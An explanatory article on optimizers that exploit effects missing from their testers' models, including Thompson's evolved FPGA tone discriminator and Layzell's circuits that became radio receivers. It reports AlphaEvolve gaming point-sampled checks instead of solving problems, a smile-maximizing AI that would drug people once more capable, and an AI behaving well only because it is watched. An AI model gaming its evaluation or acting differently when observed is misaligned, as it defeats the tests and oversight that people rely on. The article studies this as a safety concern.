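# Exploits outside the tester's model of the environment

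## What a test environment represents and what it omits

Engineers usually test a new system in a simulator, a software harness or a laboratory before they deploy it. A test in a simulator or harness can only show behaviour that works through the things the simulator or harness represents. For example, a chessboard inside a computer may exist only as a data structure that records what is on each of the sixty-four squares, with a rule for which moves are legal. A person can sweep the pieces off a physical board, but a chess program cannot do the same to this one because the data structure has no operation for it.

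Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Logical game*, an entry on a forum for research into AI alignment (how to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend), uses the name "logical chess" for the game inside the data structure. Its universe contains only a board and two players, and the rules of chess are its laws of physics. In real-world chess, a player can also bribe, drug or shoot the opponent. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich*, from a wiki on the same subject, adds that a player might sabotage the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated, or force a badly designed circuit to act as a radio and connect to a nearby wireless network. All of these actions are outside the rules of chess but allowed by the laws of physics, though some are far-fetched.

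The chess program is also part of the physical world, not just the logical game. It runs on a machine that draws power, warms up and takes a measurable time over each move. Whoever wrote the board's data structure reasonably left these out, since they have no bearing on who gives checkmate.

### The basic terms

An optimizer is any process, with or without intelligence or intent, that searches for options that score high on some measure. Examples include an evolutionary algorithm, the training run of a neural network, an AI agent working through a task, and a human attacker looking for a way into a computer.

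An evolutionary algorithm scores each candidate with a formula called a fitness function. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and virtual organisms. It gives the example of a legged robot learning to walk, for which an obvious fitness function is the distance the robot covers before it falls.

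A policy is the rule by which an agent or robot chooses actions from what it observes. The walking robot's policy might turn readings from its joints into commands for its motors. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of the move from simulation to hardware, write a policy as a function $\pi$ and score it in an environment $M$ by its expected return:

$$J_M(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t R(s_t, \pi(b_t))\right]$$

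Here $s_t$ is the true state of the robot and its surroundings at time $t$, and $b_t$ is the robot's estimate of that state from its past observations and actions. $R$ is the reward for acting on that estimate, and $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. The expectation averages over the chance events of a run. The subscript $M$ marks the environment in which the return is measured. The same policy has one return in the simulator and another in the world, and an optimizer that works in the simulator receives only the simulated return. Roboticists commonly call the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and on real hardware the "reality gap". Aljalbout and colleagues use that name for the difference between the two environments, and call the difference in results the "performance gap".

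A test environment is the simulator, software harness or laboratory set-up in which a candidate runs and receives its score. It can be very small. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) describes a harness for AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary system from Google DeepMind that rewrites computer programs. Each program proposes the coordinates of some centres. The harness rejects malformed outputs and computes a radius from the rest. The score depends only on this radius, except in one variant that also subtracts a small penalty for numerical instability.

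The tester's model is the set of states, actions and effects that the tester represents in code or assumes. In the harness just described, it consists of coordinates, a validity check and a radius. A tester who works with real equipment still has a model, even without a simulator. For example, someone who times a robot in a pen assumes that the result depends on the controller and the floor, and may never think about sunlight falling on the sensors.

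Last, a channel is any route by which a system can affect something else or be affected by it. Motors, cameras, network cables and heat are all channels. People can be channels too. Arbital's *Context disaster*, an entry on whether good behaviour in tests carries over to later use, points out that the humans who watch an isolated AI connect it to the rest of the universe.

### How evolutionary search works

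An evolutionary algorithm needs no theory of the problem it works on. For the walking robot, a run goes like this:

1. The algorithm generates a population of candidates at random. Each candidate is a string of numbers, its genome, which fixes the settings of a controller for the legs. Nearly all of them fall over at once.
2. The test environment runs every candidate, and the fitness function turns the distance each one covers into a score.
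3. The algorithm selects the higher scorers as parents and discards most of the others.
4. It produces offspring by copying the parents' genomes with small random changes (mutation) and by joining part of one parent's genome to part of another's (crossover).
5. The offspring form the next population, and the cycle of scoring, selection and variation repeats, often for hundreds or thousands of generations.

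Scoring the candidates is the slowest part of evolving a robot's behaviour. According to Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, a run typically needs hundreds of thousands of evaluations. He cites an experiment in which other researchers evolved collision-free driving, a very simple behaviour, on a small wheeled robot called a Khepera. It took 65 hours to run a hundred generations at 39 minutes each. During runs this long, batteries run down and machines break. A simulator has neither problem and can run faster than real time, which is why so much evolutionary work begins in one.

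An updated form of the method is still in use. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. The candidates were programs. The search began from a few simple programs instead of random ones, and a large language model made the mutations by editing the code. The system matched the best known result on most of the problems and beat it on several.

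The algorithm receives only a score, and no step in the cycle checks how a candidate earned it. A candidate can therefore succeed through any feature of the test environment that raises its score. Georgiev and colleagues encountered this problem and called it a "cheating phenomenon". Some of their problems require a condition to hold everywhere, such as a function never being negative, but a computer can check such a condition only at finitely many points. A function that is positive at those points but negative somewhere between them passes the check without solving the problem. The system exploited weaknesses of this kind instead of finding genuine solutions, and the researchers concluded that the evaluation must be designed as carefully as the search.

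### Simulator artefacts and unmodelled channels

A model can differ from reality by including something that reality lacks or by omitting something that reality has. Jakobi drew this distinction early. He argued that no simulation can copy the universe perfectly, so its builder must choose a limited set of real interactions to model. The simulation also has to run as a coherent whole, so the builder fills the gaps between those interactions with arbitrary values and processes. Suppose a real sensor returns some value between 0 and 13 when it points in a certain direction. The simulator has to return a particular value, and its builder might spread the values across the range or make them all 7. Unless the real sensor happens to behave the same way, that pattern has no basis in reality, but a controller can still come to depend on it.

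Such a pattern is a simulator artefact, an effect that exists in the simulator but not in reality. The gaps between AlphaEvolve's checkpoints are artefacts in the same sense, because they exist in the test but not in the true mathematical condition.

Artefacts tend to come to light during testing because the candidates that use them score well there. Suppose that one controller in ten thousand exploits a fault in the simulated physics and travels twice as far as its rivals. Selection makes it a parent, and within some generations most of the population exploits the fault. The tester sees an implausibly high score, watches a replay and repairs the simulator. Lehman and colleagues classify a group of their anecdotes as "unintended debugging" and count the exposure of hidden faults as a benefit. More search helps expose such faults because it raises the chance that some candidate will find them.

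Some exploits are harder to notice. A policy that relies slightly on a floor with too much grip seems to walk well in simulation, but the real robot slips. *Physical AI* (2026) gives an example from assembly work, where the simulator's test for success credits an insertion that reaches the right depth even though the part would not hold in a real fixture. None of the scores looks absurd, so the tester has to compare the simulator's successes with physical outcomes to find the error. The candidate still used the fault during the test, so someone who knows what to look for can find the behaviour in the recording.

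An unmodelled channel is one that exists in reality but is missing from the tester's model. Aljalbout and colleagues list many effects that robot simulators leave out, including those of the battery. A motor's torque depends on the voltage it receives, and the voltage drops under load and varies with the temperature and age of the cells, yet simulators rarely include any of this. Two policies might cover the same distance in simulation, one with gentle movements and the other with violent accelerations. If the simulator has no battery and the score is distance alone, the two receive the same score, however many times they are run. On hardware, the robot with the violent policy may run short of torque when it needs it. The tester could not have learned this from the simulator, because nothing in it responds to the load on a battery.

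A single omission, such as leaving out the battery, can produce both mismatches. A simulator without a battery supplies full torque at every moment, an artefact that a policy can exploit. If a tester notices this, capping the torque removes that artefact but doesn't reproduce a real battery's other effects. For instance, a sagging supply can reset the robot's onboard computer, which still never happens in the simulator with capped torque.

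An unmodelled channel is a more serious problem for a tester than an artefact, mainly because the test gives no evidence of it. The optimizer's own search brings out traces of any artefact that matters, but a system that would use a missing channel in the world can produce the same test record as one that never would. The consequences also differ. A policy that depends on an artefact will usually do less in reality than it did in the test, although Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a failed transfer can endanger the robot and the people near it. A system with an unmodelled channel can do more than the tester allowed for, or be affected by something the tester had no reason to guard against.

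This argument needs a qualification for tests on real equipment, where the channel is physically present whether or not anyone has thought of it. A candidate can use the channel during the test and score well because of it. The tester then credits the high score to the wrong cause, and may discover the mistake only after moving the candidate to another room or machine.

### From weaker systems to stronger ones

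Such cases interest people who work on AI safety because AI developers depend on the same kind of inference. Developers give today's systems an objective, watch what they do in test environments, and want to infer how a stronger system with the same objective would behave in the world. *Context disaster* quotes the philosopher John Danaher, who describes the hopeful version of this inference as the "safety test objection" to predictions of AI catastrophe. The objection is that developers could test an AI rigorously in a constrained environment before its release, and that this should ensure it poses no existential risk.

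Arbital compares testing an AI to drawing samples from a barrel. A weak AI in a constrained environment is barrel A, and a strong AI in the open world is barrel B. Repeated independent draws from A give statistical guarantees about further draws from A, but not about draws from B. We may still learn something about B from them if the barrels are alike in the right respects.

The entry illustrates the worry with a deliberately oversimplified story about an AI whose objective is to produce smiles. While it is weak, the only way it can make people smile is to do its tasks well. With more ability and more equipment it could administer heroin, or pull faces into shape with steel fingers. The objective has stayed the same throughout, and only the set of options has grown. In symbols, let $V$ measure what people actually value, with zero for the outcome in which nobody runs the AI at all. Let $\pi_1^*$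 be the policy that scores best on the AI's own objective among the few options open to it in testing, and $\pi_2^*$ the one that scores best among the many open to it later. The case to fear is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid \pi_1^*] > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}[V \mid \pi_2^*] < 0.$$

The options can grow because the system has become better at finding them, or because it has left an environment that lacked them. In practice both may happen together. (The entry treats separately an AI that behaves well in the test because it expects its programmers to correct it otherwise. The smiles example needs no such deception in order to go wrong.)

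The Arbital article does not claim that the barrels settle the matter. It asks how surprised we should be, on a scale from 1 to 10, if good results during development fail to carry over, and says that people who expect alignment to be difficult would answer about 1. Someone who shares Danaher's objection would presumably give a much higher number. The two sides disagree about how much testers can learn from a weaker optimizer, in an environment they built, about a stronger one that has the same objective and can reach channels they left out.

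## Adrian Thompson's evolved tone discriminator

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes how an evolutionary algorithm configured a real chip to distinguish a low tone from a high one. Adrian Thompson did the work at the University of Sussex in the mid-1990s. The circuit relies on physical properties of the silicon that digital designers leave out of their calculations. The search could use these properties because every candidate ran on a physical chip rather than in a simulator.

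### The chip and its digital model

The chip was a Xilinx XC6216, a field-programmable gate array (FPGA). An FPGA is a grid of small logic circuits, called cells, whose functions and connections the user can set after buying the chip. The XC6216 has 64 by 64 cells. Each cell connects to its four neighbours and can compute any Boolean function of two inputs, such as AND or OR. A cell can also act as a multiplexer, a switch that uses a third input to select which of two inputs to pass on. A memory on the chip holds these settings, and a computer can rewrite it at any time. Thompson (1995) had already proposed treating this memory as a genome, since changing its bits changes the circuit. No setting can damage an XC6216, so it is safe to try random ones.

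The cells act as logic gates, which are small groups of transistors whose output voltage varies continuously. Engineers treat that output as always 0 or 1, which is usually accurate enough because the transistors' very high amplification drives the voltage quickly to one extreme or the other. For the few nanoseconds when a gate is switching, this description is false because the voltage passes through the values in between.

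Digital designers follow rules that stop these moments from affecting the result. The most important is that a feedback loop, in which a gate's output can later affect its own input, may pass its signal on only at particular instants, usually clock ticks. This gives every gate time to settle first. Designs without a global clock control this timing with local signals between parts of the circuit.

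Before the experiment, Thompson, Harvey and Husbands pointed out in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* that these rules restrict designers to circuits for which the digital model holds, because a designer can ignore the analogue behaviour of transistors only by suppressing it. An algorithm that scores circuits on real hardware doesn't need the model, because it measures the effect of each change directly. They saw no reason to keep the rules in that case, and thought the wider range of behaviour might be useful.

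Thompson wanted the search to find designs outside the digital model, and he built the experiment to allow this. The tone discriminator is evidence of what a search can find when nothing confines it to a model. Thompson was not deceived, although people sometimes tell the story as if he was.

### The experiment

The circuit had to hold its output at 5 volts for one tone and at 0 volts for the other. The tones were square waves of 1 kHz and 10 kHz, with periods of 1 millisecond and 0.1 milliseconds. A clock to time the waves, or a resistor and capacitor to filter them, would have made this trivial, but Thompson supplied neither. The algorithm could use a corner of the chip measuring 10 by 10 cells, with one input and one output. A signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds, and the circuit had to distinguish waves with periods about five orders of magnitude longer, which many people thought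 was impossible.

Each genome was a string of 1,800 bits, 18 for each of the hundred cells. The first generation consisted of 50 random genomes. To make each later generation, the algorithm copied the best genome unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents it chose by rank, with an average of 2.7 mutations per genome.

To score a candidate, a desktop computer reset the chip, loaded the 1,800 bits and played ten half-second tones, five of each frequency in random order. An analogue integrator added up the output voltage over each tone. Let $i_t$ be its reading at the end of tone $t$, $S_1$ the set of five 1 kHz tones and $S_{10}$ the set of five 10 kHz tones. Apart from a constant factor, which cannot affect a ranking, the fitness function was

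$$F \propto \left| k_1 \sum_{t \in S_1} i_t - k_2 \sum_{t \in S_{10}} i_t \right|$$

with $k_1 = 1/30730.746$ and $k_2 = 1/30527.973$.

The function rewards a large difference between the average output voltages during the two tones. It uses the absolute value, so either tone can produce the high output. The two constants keep a circuit that merely connects its input to its output from earning a score. Such a circuit cannot tell the tones apart, but the integrator gave slightly different readings for the two square waves, so it would have scored a little above zero. With both constants at 1, the search got stuck on these circuits. Thompson measured the effect and chose constants that cancelled it. He had also tried a cruder score, which registered only whether the output was above or below the threshold between 0 and 1. That failed, and he stresses that the score has to reward very small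 improvements.

The formula does not refer to logic, the number of cells in use, or whether the circuit would work on a warmer day or on another chip.

Testing one candidate took five seconds, so a generation took a little over four minutes and 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. The best of the random starting circuits produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input, and noise alone gave it a score above zero. By generation 220 the best circuit was mostly copying its input to its output, with an added ripple faster than the chip can make logic transitions. By generation 1,100 the output stayed almost perfectly high for the 1 kHz tone, but it still copied the 10 kHz one. By generation 1,400 the output was less regular, mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other. Thompson wrote that the waveforms at generation 2,550 would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". By generation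 2,800 the output had reversed, and was low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz. The last stray spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100, and the best individual of generation 5,000 switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts with no delay visible on an oscilloscope.

### Cells with no connection to the output

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first traced every path of wires and gates leading to the output. About half of the cells and wires were on no such path, so in a digital circuit they could not affect the output.

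He then checked this by clamping, which means fixing a cell's output at a constant 0 or 1. A program clamped a randomly chosen cell, measured the fitness again, and kept the clamp only if the fitness had not fallen. It repeated this to build up the largest set of cells that the circuit could do without. Some cells had effects too small for the program to detect one at a time, but clamping them together did noticeable harm. For these he watched the oscilloscope for several minutes after each change.

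Some of the 32 remaining cells, shaded grey in Thompson's diagram, had no connected path to the output. Clamping one of the grey cells in the top-left corner of the circuit had a small effect, adding some unwanted pulses to the output or making it change slightly late when the tone changed. Clamping the grey cell at the bottom right badly degraded the circuit, even though no other cell takes that cell's computed output as an input. Two working connections do pass through that cell. Thompson suggested that the grey cells affect their immediate neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

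A clockless circuit of 32 cells is very small for this task, and Thompson thought its size might not be a coincidence. He and his colleagues had argued that a population under constant mutation tends to drift towards genomes that most mutations leave unharmed. A smaller circuit has fewer cells that a mutation could disrupt.

### How the circuit measures a pulse

In 1999, Thompson and Paul Layzell, a colleague at Sussex, published an analysis of how the circuit works. The analysis was awkward because the circuit ran on an FPGA. In *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* (1998), Layzell had complained that test equipment can reach only a small region of such a chip, and that routing an internal signal to an outside pin can upset the circuit under study.

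They first assumed that every cell was an ordinary gate and drew the circuit as a logic diagram with three parts, A, B and C. All three contain feedback loops that break the design rules. But when the input goes high, it forces a series of gates to fixed values. An OR gate, for example, outputs 1 whenever either input is 1. Within about 20 nanoseconds, this freezes every gate in A and B until the input falls. Part C, which produces the output, holds its value in its own loop.

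The circuit's output changes only immediately after the input falls. The input stays high for 500 microseconds in each cycle of the 1 kHz tone and for 50 microseconds in each cycle of the 10 kHz tone. Thompson and Layzell also tried single pulses, which were never used during evolution, and the circuit classified those correctly too. The output settled at the right value for the pulse's length within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse ending. But the gates had been static for almost the whole pulse, so no oscillation or counter could have timed it.

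They found this hard to believe and checked it in several ways. During a pulse, the chip's power consumption fell back to its resting level. They brought internal signals out to a pin one at a time. This sometimes broke the circuit, but they observed at least one signal from every loop while the circuit still worked, and none showed any activity. They also built a detector from two spare cells to catch pulses too brief to reach a pin, and it detected none.

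They then tried to reproduce the behaviour away from the chip. A digital simulation never distinguished the tones, even when they varied the time delays and added parasitic capacitances, the small unintended stores of charge between nearby conductors. They also rebuilt the circuit from separate multiplexer chips, imitating how the FPGA implements its gates and its relative delays, but that didn't work either.

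Something in the FPGA evidently retains a trace of how long the pulse lasted. Thompson and Layzell ruled out circulating pulses, heating of the chip by its own activity, and metastability, in which a gate hovers between 0 and 1. They guessed that some unknown parasitic capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse, but said they could not be sure.

The rest of the mechanism was easier to explain. When the input falls, part A starts to oscillate, and the first 100 nanoseconds of oscillation vary with the length of the pulse. Parts B and C turn this variation into a steady output, a step that Thompson and Layzell managed to simulate. The delays on the connections from A to the other parts are critical, and every grey cell is either part of one of these connections or next to one. Changing the delays in the simulation had an effect similar to interfering with the grey cells. The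 grey cells therefore influence the output by adjusting the timing of a few sensitive signals, though this doesn't explain exactly how an unconnected cell alters the delay beside it.

Thompson and Layzell also went back through the run to find the first circuit that responded to frequency. Its immediate ancestor did not respond, yet the two had identical logic diagrams. They differed in details such as the source of an input that a cell did not use. The two circuits are therefore identical in the digital model, although only one had any of the ability that the algorithm was selecting for.

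A tester who loaded the final configuration into the digital simulator would have concluded that it could not do the task, and a search in that simulator would have had no basis for selecting it. Thompson and Layzell added parasitic capacitance, the general kind of effect they suspected, to the simulation, but this did not capture the specific effect that mattered.

### How far the circuit depended on its surroundings

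Popular accounts of the circuit exaggerate the measured results. *Circuit Shorts* (2021), from the electronics magazine Elektor, describes some apparently unnecessary parts of the circuit as "essential to its correct performance". That description fits the grey cell at the bottom right, but it overstates the importance of the cells in the corner, whose loss caused only occasional faults. People also describe the circuit as if it stopped working as soon as it was moved to another chip or the room warmed up.

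During the run the chip's case was at about 31°C, give or take 5 degrees, and the final circuit worked perfectly over that whole range. At 31.2°C it had a wide margin for error, since its output was steady at 5 volts for any frequency above 4.5 kHz and at 0 volts for any below 1.6 kHz. Thompson then heated the chip to 43.0°C with a 60-watt light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. The frequencies at which the output changed over moved with the temperature. At 43.0°C the output for the high tone dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time, and at 23.5°C the output for the low tone sometimes jumped to 5 volts. The circuit still worked at these temperatures, but unreliably. Thompson thought this unsurprising, because the circuit's only time reference is the behaviour of its components, which depends on temperature.

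Thompson tested whether the circuit depended on particular silicon by loading the final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The individual that had been best in the old region lost about 7% of its fitness, but another was within 0.1% of perfect fitness in the new region. After 100 more generations of evolution there, the population had recovered perfect performance. When he moved this new population back to the original region, the current best individual again did worse, and another one behaved perfectly.

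The 1999 analysis reports that performance also degraded on a different chip of the same type. It gives no figure for that loss, and the 7% does not refer to it.

These results show that the circuits depended partly on one piece of silicon, and that a little more evolution could repair this. The fitness scores did not reveal the dependence because every candidate had run in the same corner of the same chip. Thompson suspected it because he knew that no two chips have exactly the same delays and capacitances, and he confirmed it by moving the circuits.

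### Evolving on several chips at once

As a remedy, Thompson proposed testing each candidate circuit on about ten nominally identical chips. He would take the chips from separate batches so that they differed as much as possible, hold them at different temperatures with electric heat pumps, and run them at a range of supply voltages. Each candidate's score would reflect its performance across all these conditions, so a circuit that relied on the peculiarities of one chip would do badly on the others. Since the chips can run in parallel, the search would be no slower. Roboticists now do something similar when they vary their simulators during training.

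Thompson did not promise success, since no set of chips covers every combination of conditions. But he thought there was good reason to believe that evolution could be made to find general solutions more easily than specialised ones. He was encouraged by how easily the population had adapted to a new region.

Thompson pursued the plan in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998), using an apparatus called the "Evolvatron". *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021) describes it as an artificial environment that put candidates through a set of controlled conditions to make the final circuit more robust.

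Thompson and Layzell (2000), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, then evolved a new tone discriminator on four chips at once. Silva and Floriano (2009), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronic Design*, a set of student slides from the University of São Paulo, summarise the method. The algorithm kept a single circuit. At each step it changed three settings at random, and it undid the changes if the new version was worse. If $E_c$ is a circuit's score on chip $c$, its fitness was

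$$F = \min_{c = 1, \dots, 4} E_c.$$

A circuit could therefore score no higher than it did on its worst chip. With averaging, an excellent result on one chip could have made up for a poor one on another. Each $E_c$ also included a penalty for output that flickered during a constant tone.

According to Silva and Floriano, the resulting circuit worked almost perfectly and withstood changes in temperature. The result is promising, but their account is brief and second-hand and gives no temperature range. The search could also now synchronise any cell to a clock, whereas the original experiment had no clock. A clock gives a circuit a time reference other than its own temperature-dependent delays, so some of the improvement may have come from the clock rather than the variety of chips.

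Using several chips exposes a circuit's reliance only on features that differ between them. If all four had shared a power supply, for example, a circuit that relied on some quirk of that supply would have done equally well on every chip, and its minimum score would have been as high as a robust circuit's.

In simulations reported by Tech Briefs, researchers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory found that an AND gate evolved to work at 27°C deteriorated as the temperature rose to 180°C. Evolving it again at 180°C nearly restored the correct function. This method can help only after someone notices that conditions have changed.

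### Experiments on newer chips

Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series soon after Thompson's experiment. Its configuration format had been publicly documented, which was unusual. Manufacturers increasingly kept their formats secret, and that largely halted this kind of research. It became practical again after hobbyists worked out the format of the Lattice iCE40, a cheap modern FPGA. Whitley and colleagues used this chip in an open-source platform that lets others repeat such experiments.

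They started by measuring how much nominally identical chips differ. They hand-designed an oscillator made of a chain of cells that fire one after another, and loaded the same configuration into four chips at room temperature. The chips ran at 9.365, 9.503, 9.538 and 9.912 MHz, a spread of about 6%. These differences come from the chips themselves and can affect any circuit that depends on exact delays.

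Whitley and colleagues then evolved an oscillator to match a target frequency, using 96 cells and no clock. The fitness function was the inverse of the difference between the target and the number of pulses counted in one second. The counter registered a pulse whenever the voltage rose past 2 volts. The best circuit produced a steady high voltage with irregular dips, and each recovery from a dip counted as a pulse. Its frequency varied by as much as 100 Hz, but the fitness function used only the total count, which matched the target.

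When they loaded this circuit into three other chips, two gave no measurable output and the third oscillated at around 30 kHz, far from the frequency it had evolved to produce. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output fell to 0 volts, and normal behaviour returned as the chip cooled. After refrigeration at 7°C, the output took several minutes to appear. These results are much closer to the popular legend than anything Thompson measured. The comparison is loose, though, because the task and the chip were different, the run lasted only 100 generations, and the circuit was unstable even on the chip where it evolved. Dependence on one chip evidently varies a good deal between evolved circuits, so Thompson's 7% figure does not predict how another circuit will behave.

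Whitley and colleagues were still working on the tone discriminator itself when they published. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports a successful replication, also on an iCE40, with a set-up that could reconfigure the chip at over 130 times the rate of earlier approaches. Evolving a tone discriminator therefore does not depend on a peculiarity of the discontinued Xilinx chip. But the new circuit may use a different physical effect, so the replication alone does not establish what stored the pulse length in Thompson's circuit.

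## The evolved radio and circuits that used laboratory equipment

Thompson's colleague Paul Layzell built a board for evolving circuits that is much easier to examine than an FPGA. He used it to evolve oscillators, which produce a regular wave, and found that some high-scoring circuits were picking up radio signals from computers in the laboratory. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell (2002) describe the experiment and argue that a simulation could not, in practice, have produced such a result.

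### The evolvable motherboard

The board, which Layzell called the evolvable motherboard, has about 1,500 electronic switches on a triangular grid of wires. Transistors or other components sit on small plug-in boards, and the switches determine how they connect to each other, the power supply, and the input and output. A genome specifies which switches are on, and a PC can set all of them in less than a millisecond. Layzell estimated that the board allows around $10^{420}$ circuits, most of them useless because they join every wire to every other.

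A closed switch on the board is a semiconductor device with a resistance of about 50 ohms and a little capacitance, although a wiring diagram shows it as a plain connection. Evolved circuits made use of these properties. In one early run, Layzell started the search from a poor NOT gate, a circuit that should give a high output for a low input and a low output for a high one. Over 470 generations its score tripled, although the gate still consisted of a single transistor connected at the same points. Most of the improvement came from extra switches between the transistor and the 0-volt line, which acted as resistors in parallel and gave the gate the low resistance it needed there.

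### The oscillator task

An electronic oscillator is usually timed by a capacitor discharging through a resistor. Lower frequencies require larger capacitors, which are difficult to build into a chip, so manufacturers generally add them externally, at some expense. Layzell wanted an oscillator that ran at exactly 25 kHz without any capacitors. He gave the algorithm ten transistors and the switches. Thompson's circuit had suggested that evolution might produce a circuit that used stray electrical properties for timing.

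A converter turned the frequency of each candidate's output into a voltage, with 3 volts standing for 25 kHz. It responded only to signals with an amplitude above 10 millivolts. After setting the switches, the computer waited 5 milliseconds for the instruments to settle and then took 20 samples at intervals of 100 microseconds, which makes a test of 2 milliseconds. The fitness function was

$$F = \begin{cases} a + k\,\dfrac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\left(f_{\text{target}} - \left|f_{\text{target}} - f\right|\right) & \text{if } f > 60 \text{ Hz} \\[2ex] a & \text{if } f \le 60 \text{ Hz} \end{cases}$$

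Here $a$ is the average amplitude of the output and $f$ its average frequency over the 20 samples. The lowest and highest sampled frequencies are $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$, and $k$ is the converter's constant, 3 volts per 25,000 Hz.

The bracket is largest when the average frequency is 25 kHz, and it shrinks by one for every hertz of error in either direction. The ratio $f_{\min}/f_{\max}$ equals 1 for a constant frequency and falls as the samples spread out. Suppose a circuit averages 24 kHz, with samples between 22 and 26 kHz. The bracket is 24,000, which $k$ converts to 2.88 volts, and the ratio of 0.85 reduces this to about 2.44 volts. A perfect oscillator would score 3 volts plus its amplitude.

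Layzell included the amplitude term to get the search started. A network of transistors oscillates only if its voltages and currents are set precisely, which almost never happens in a random network. In preliminary runs he had rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of actual oscillation, and this gave the search too little guidance. He therefore rewarded any output, even noise. A circuit that amplified stray noise now scored higher than a silent one, so selection could favour it and build on it.

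Layzell set the 60 Hz limit to exclude hum from Britain's mains electricity, which alternates at 50 Hz. Without the limit, a circuit could have earned credit for frequency by picking up the hum. He had therefore foreseen that a candidate might score with a signal from its surroundings.

Ten of the 20 runs succeeded, producing oscillators within 1% of the target frequency and with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. According to Bird and Layzell, these were the first oscillators evolved on physical hardware to reach their target frequencies. How they work is still unclear. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected in the real circuit did not oscillate.

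### How some circuits came to work as radio receivers

Other circuits also achieved high fitness, but an oscilloscope showed that they weren't oscillating stably. Their outputs were only about 10 to 50 millivolts, and the frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs.

A radio receiver needs an aerial, a conductor in which passing radio waves produce a small voltage. The copper tracks on the motherboard's printed circuit board served as one. The receiver also needs a very high input impedance (opposition to current), because the voltage would collapse if it drew much current from the aerial. The tracks led to an open switch. On a wiring diagram an open switch connects nothing, but the real one had a high but finite impedance of at least 100 million ohms. The transistors amplified the faint signal that resulted, which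 happened to be steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score.

The researchers confirmed the high impedance by observing that, in many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close to the board. It stayed high while the person remained there and fell if the person was earthed.

The scoring was partly responsible for this failure. Layzell wanted a lasting oscillation, but the test covered only 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency. A longer test would probably have lowered these circuits' scores, even if nobody had thought about the PCs. Whitley and colleagues later suggested that even their one-second test may have been too short to enforce a stable frequency. Requiring an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts, the level that the successful oscillators reached, would also have excluded the receivers. The reward for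 amplified noise helped the receivers too, but mainly as a step towards earning the rest of the score. If $a$ is in volts, as the frequency term is, an output of 50 millivolts added only 0.05 to the score, so a high score must have come mostly from the apparent frequency.

The remaining part came from the surroundings, and better scoring would not have removed it. The formula doesn't take into account where a signal originates. If one of the PCs had emitted a strong, steady signal at 25 kHz, a circuit that amplified it could have passed a test of any length, but would have stopped producing the signal when someone switched the PC off. In a simulator without radio waves, the same formula might still have rewarded amplified noise, but no circuit could have become a receiver.

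Later accounts simplify the story. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) describes a single circuit that passed the hum of a nearby computer into the attached oscilloscope, but the score came from the frequency converter, and the oscilloscope exposed the problem. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes from machine learning, Dharna, Lu and colleagues write that the algorithm exploited physical properties "that a human programmer would never have thought to model". That goes too far, because Layzell had thought about interference and taken precautions against mains hum, although he had not considered this particular source.

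### An oscilloscope, a soldering iron and the order of the switches

Layzell had already seen a circuit use laboratory equipment when he evolved a NOT gate from random starting circuits. After 2,500 generations, the best circuit scored about 133,000 out of an expected maximum of 140,000, and its behaviour on the oscilloscope was nearly perfect. But it had no connection to the 0-volt line, which a circuit needs to return current to the supply, so it should not have worked.

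The current was returning through the oscilloscope. An oscilloscope has a very high input resistance, 10 million ohms in this case, so that it barely disturbs what it measures. With Layzell's 2.8-volt supply, that resistance lets through less than a third of a microamp, which was enough for the gate to work. When he unplugged the instrument, the gate stopped working. The circuit was otherwise robust, and scored almost the same when he replaced its transistors. Someone who tested it only by changing the components would have judged it reliable.

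A simulation in SPICE, a standard program for modelling circuits, reproduced this behaviour once it included a resistance to represent the oscilloscope. Layzell knew by then to include the oscilloscope, without which the simulated circuit would have had no return path.

Some of the evolved oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench from the mains. The laboratory had high-quality power supplies and extensive mains filtering, but a tiny disturbance in the supply voltage apparently still got through. The oscillators worked again whenever the computer reloaded them, whether the iron was on or off, so they did not need the iron to run.

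The circuit needed the computer to set its switches in the original order, and it failed to oscillate when the researchers loaded the same configuration in a different order. They attributed this to some initial condition, such as a stored charge, that arose only when the switches changed in the original order. If so, the disturbance from the iron may have destroyed this condition, and reloading may have restored it. The genome records which switches are on but not the order in which they are set, so two boards with the same genome could behave differently.

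Similar effects have occurred outside Layzell's laboratory. Jason Lohn, who led research on evolvable hardware at NASA's Ames Research Center, told Salon about experiments in which researchers mistakenly powered a circuit through a faulty wire. Repairing the wire often ruined many of the most promising circuits.

### The argument that simulations cannot evolve new sensors

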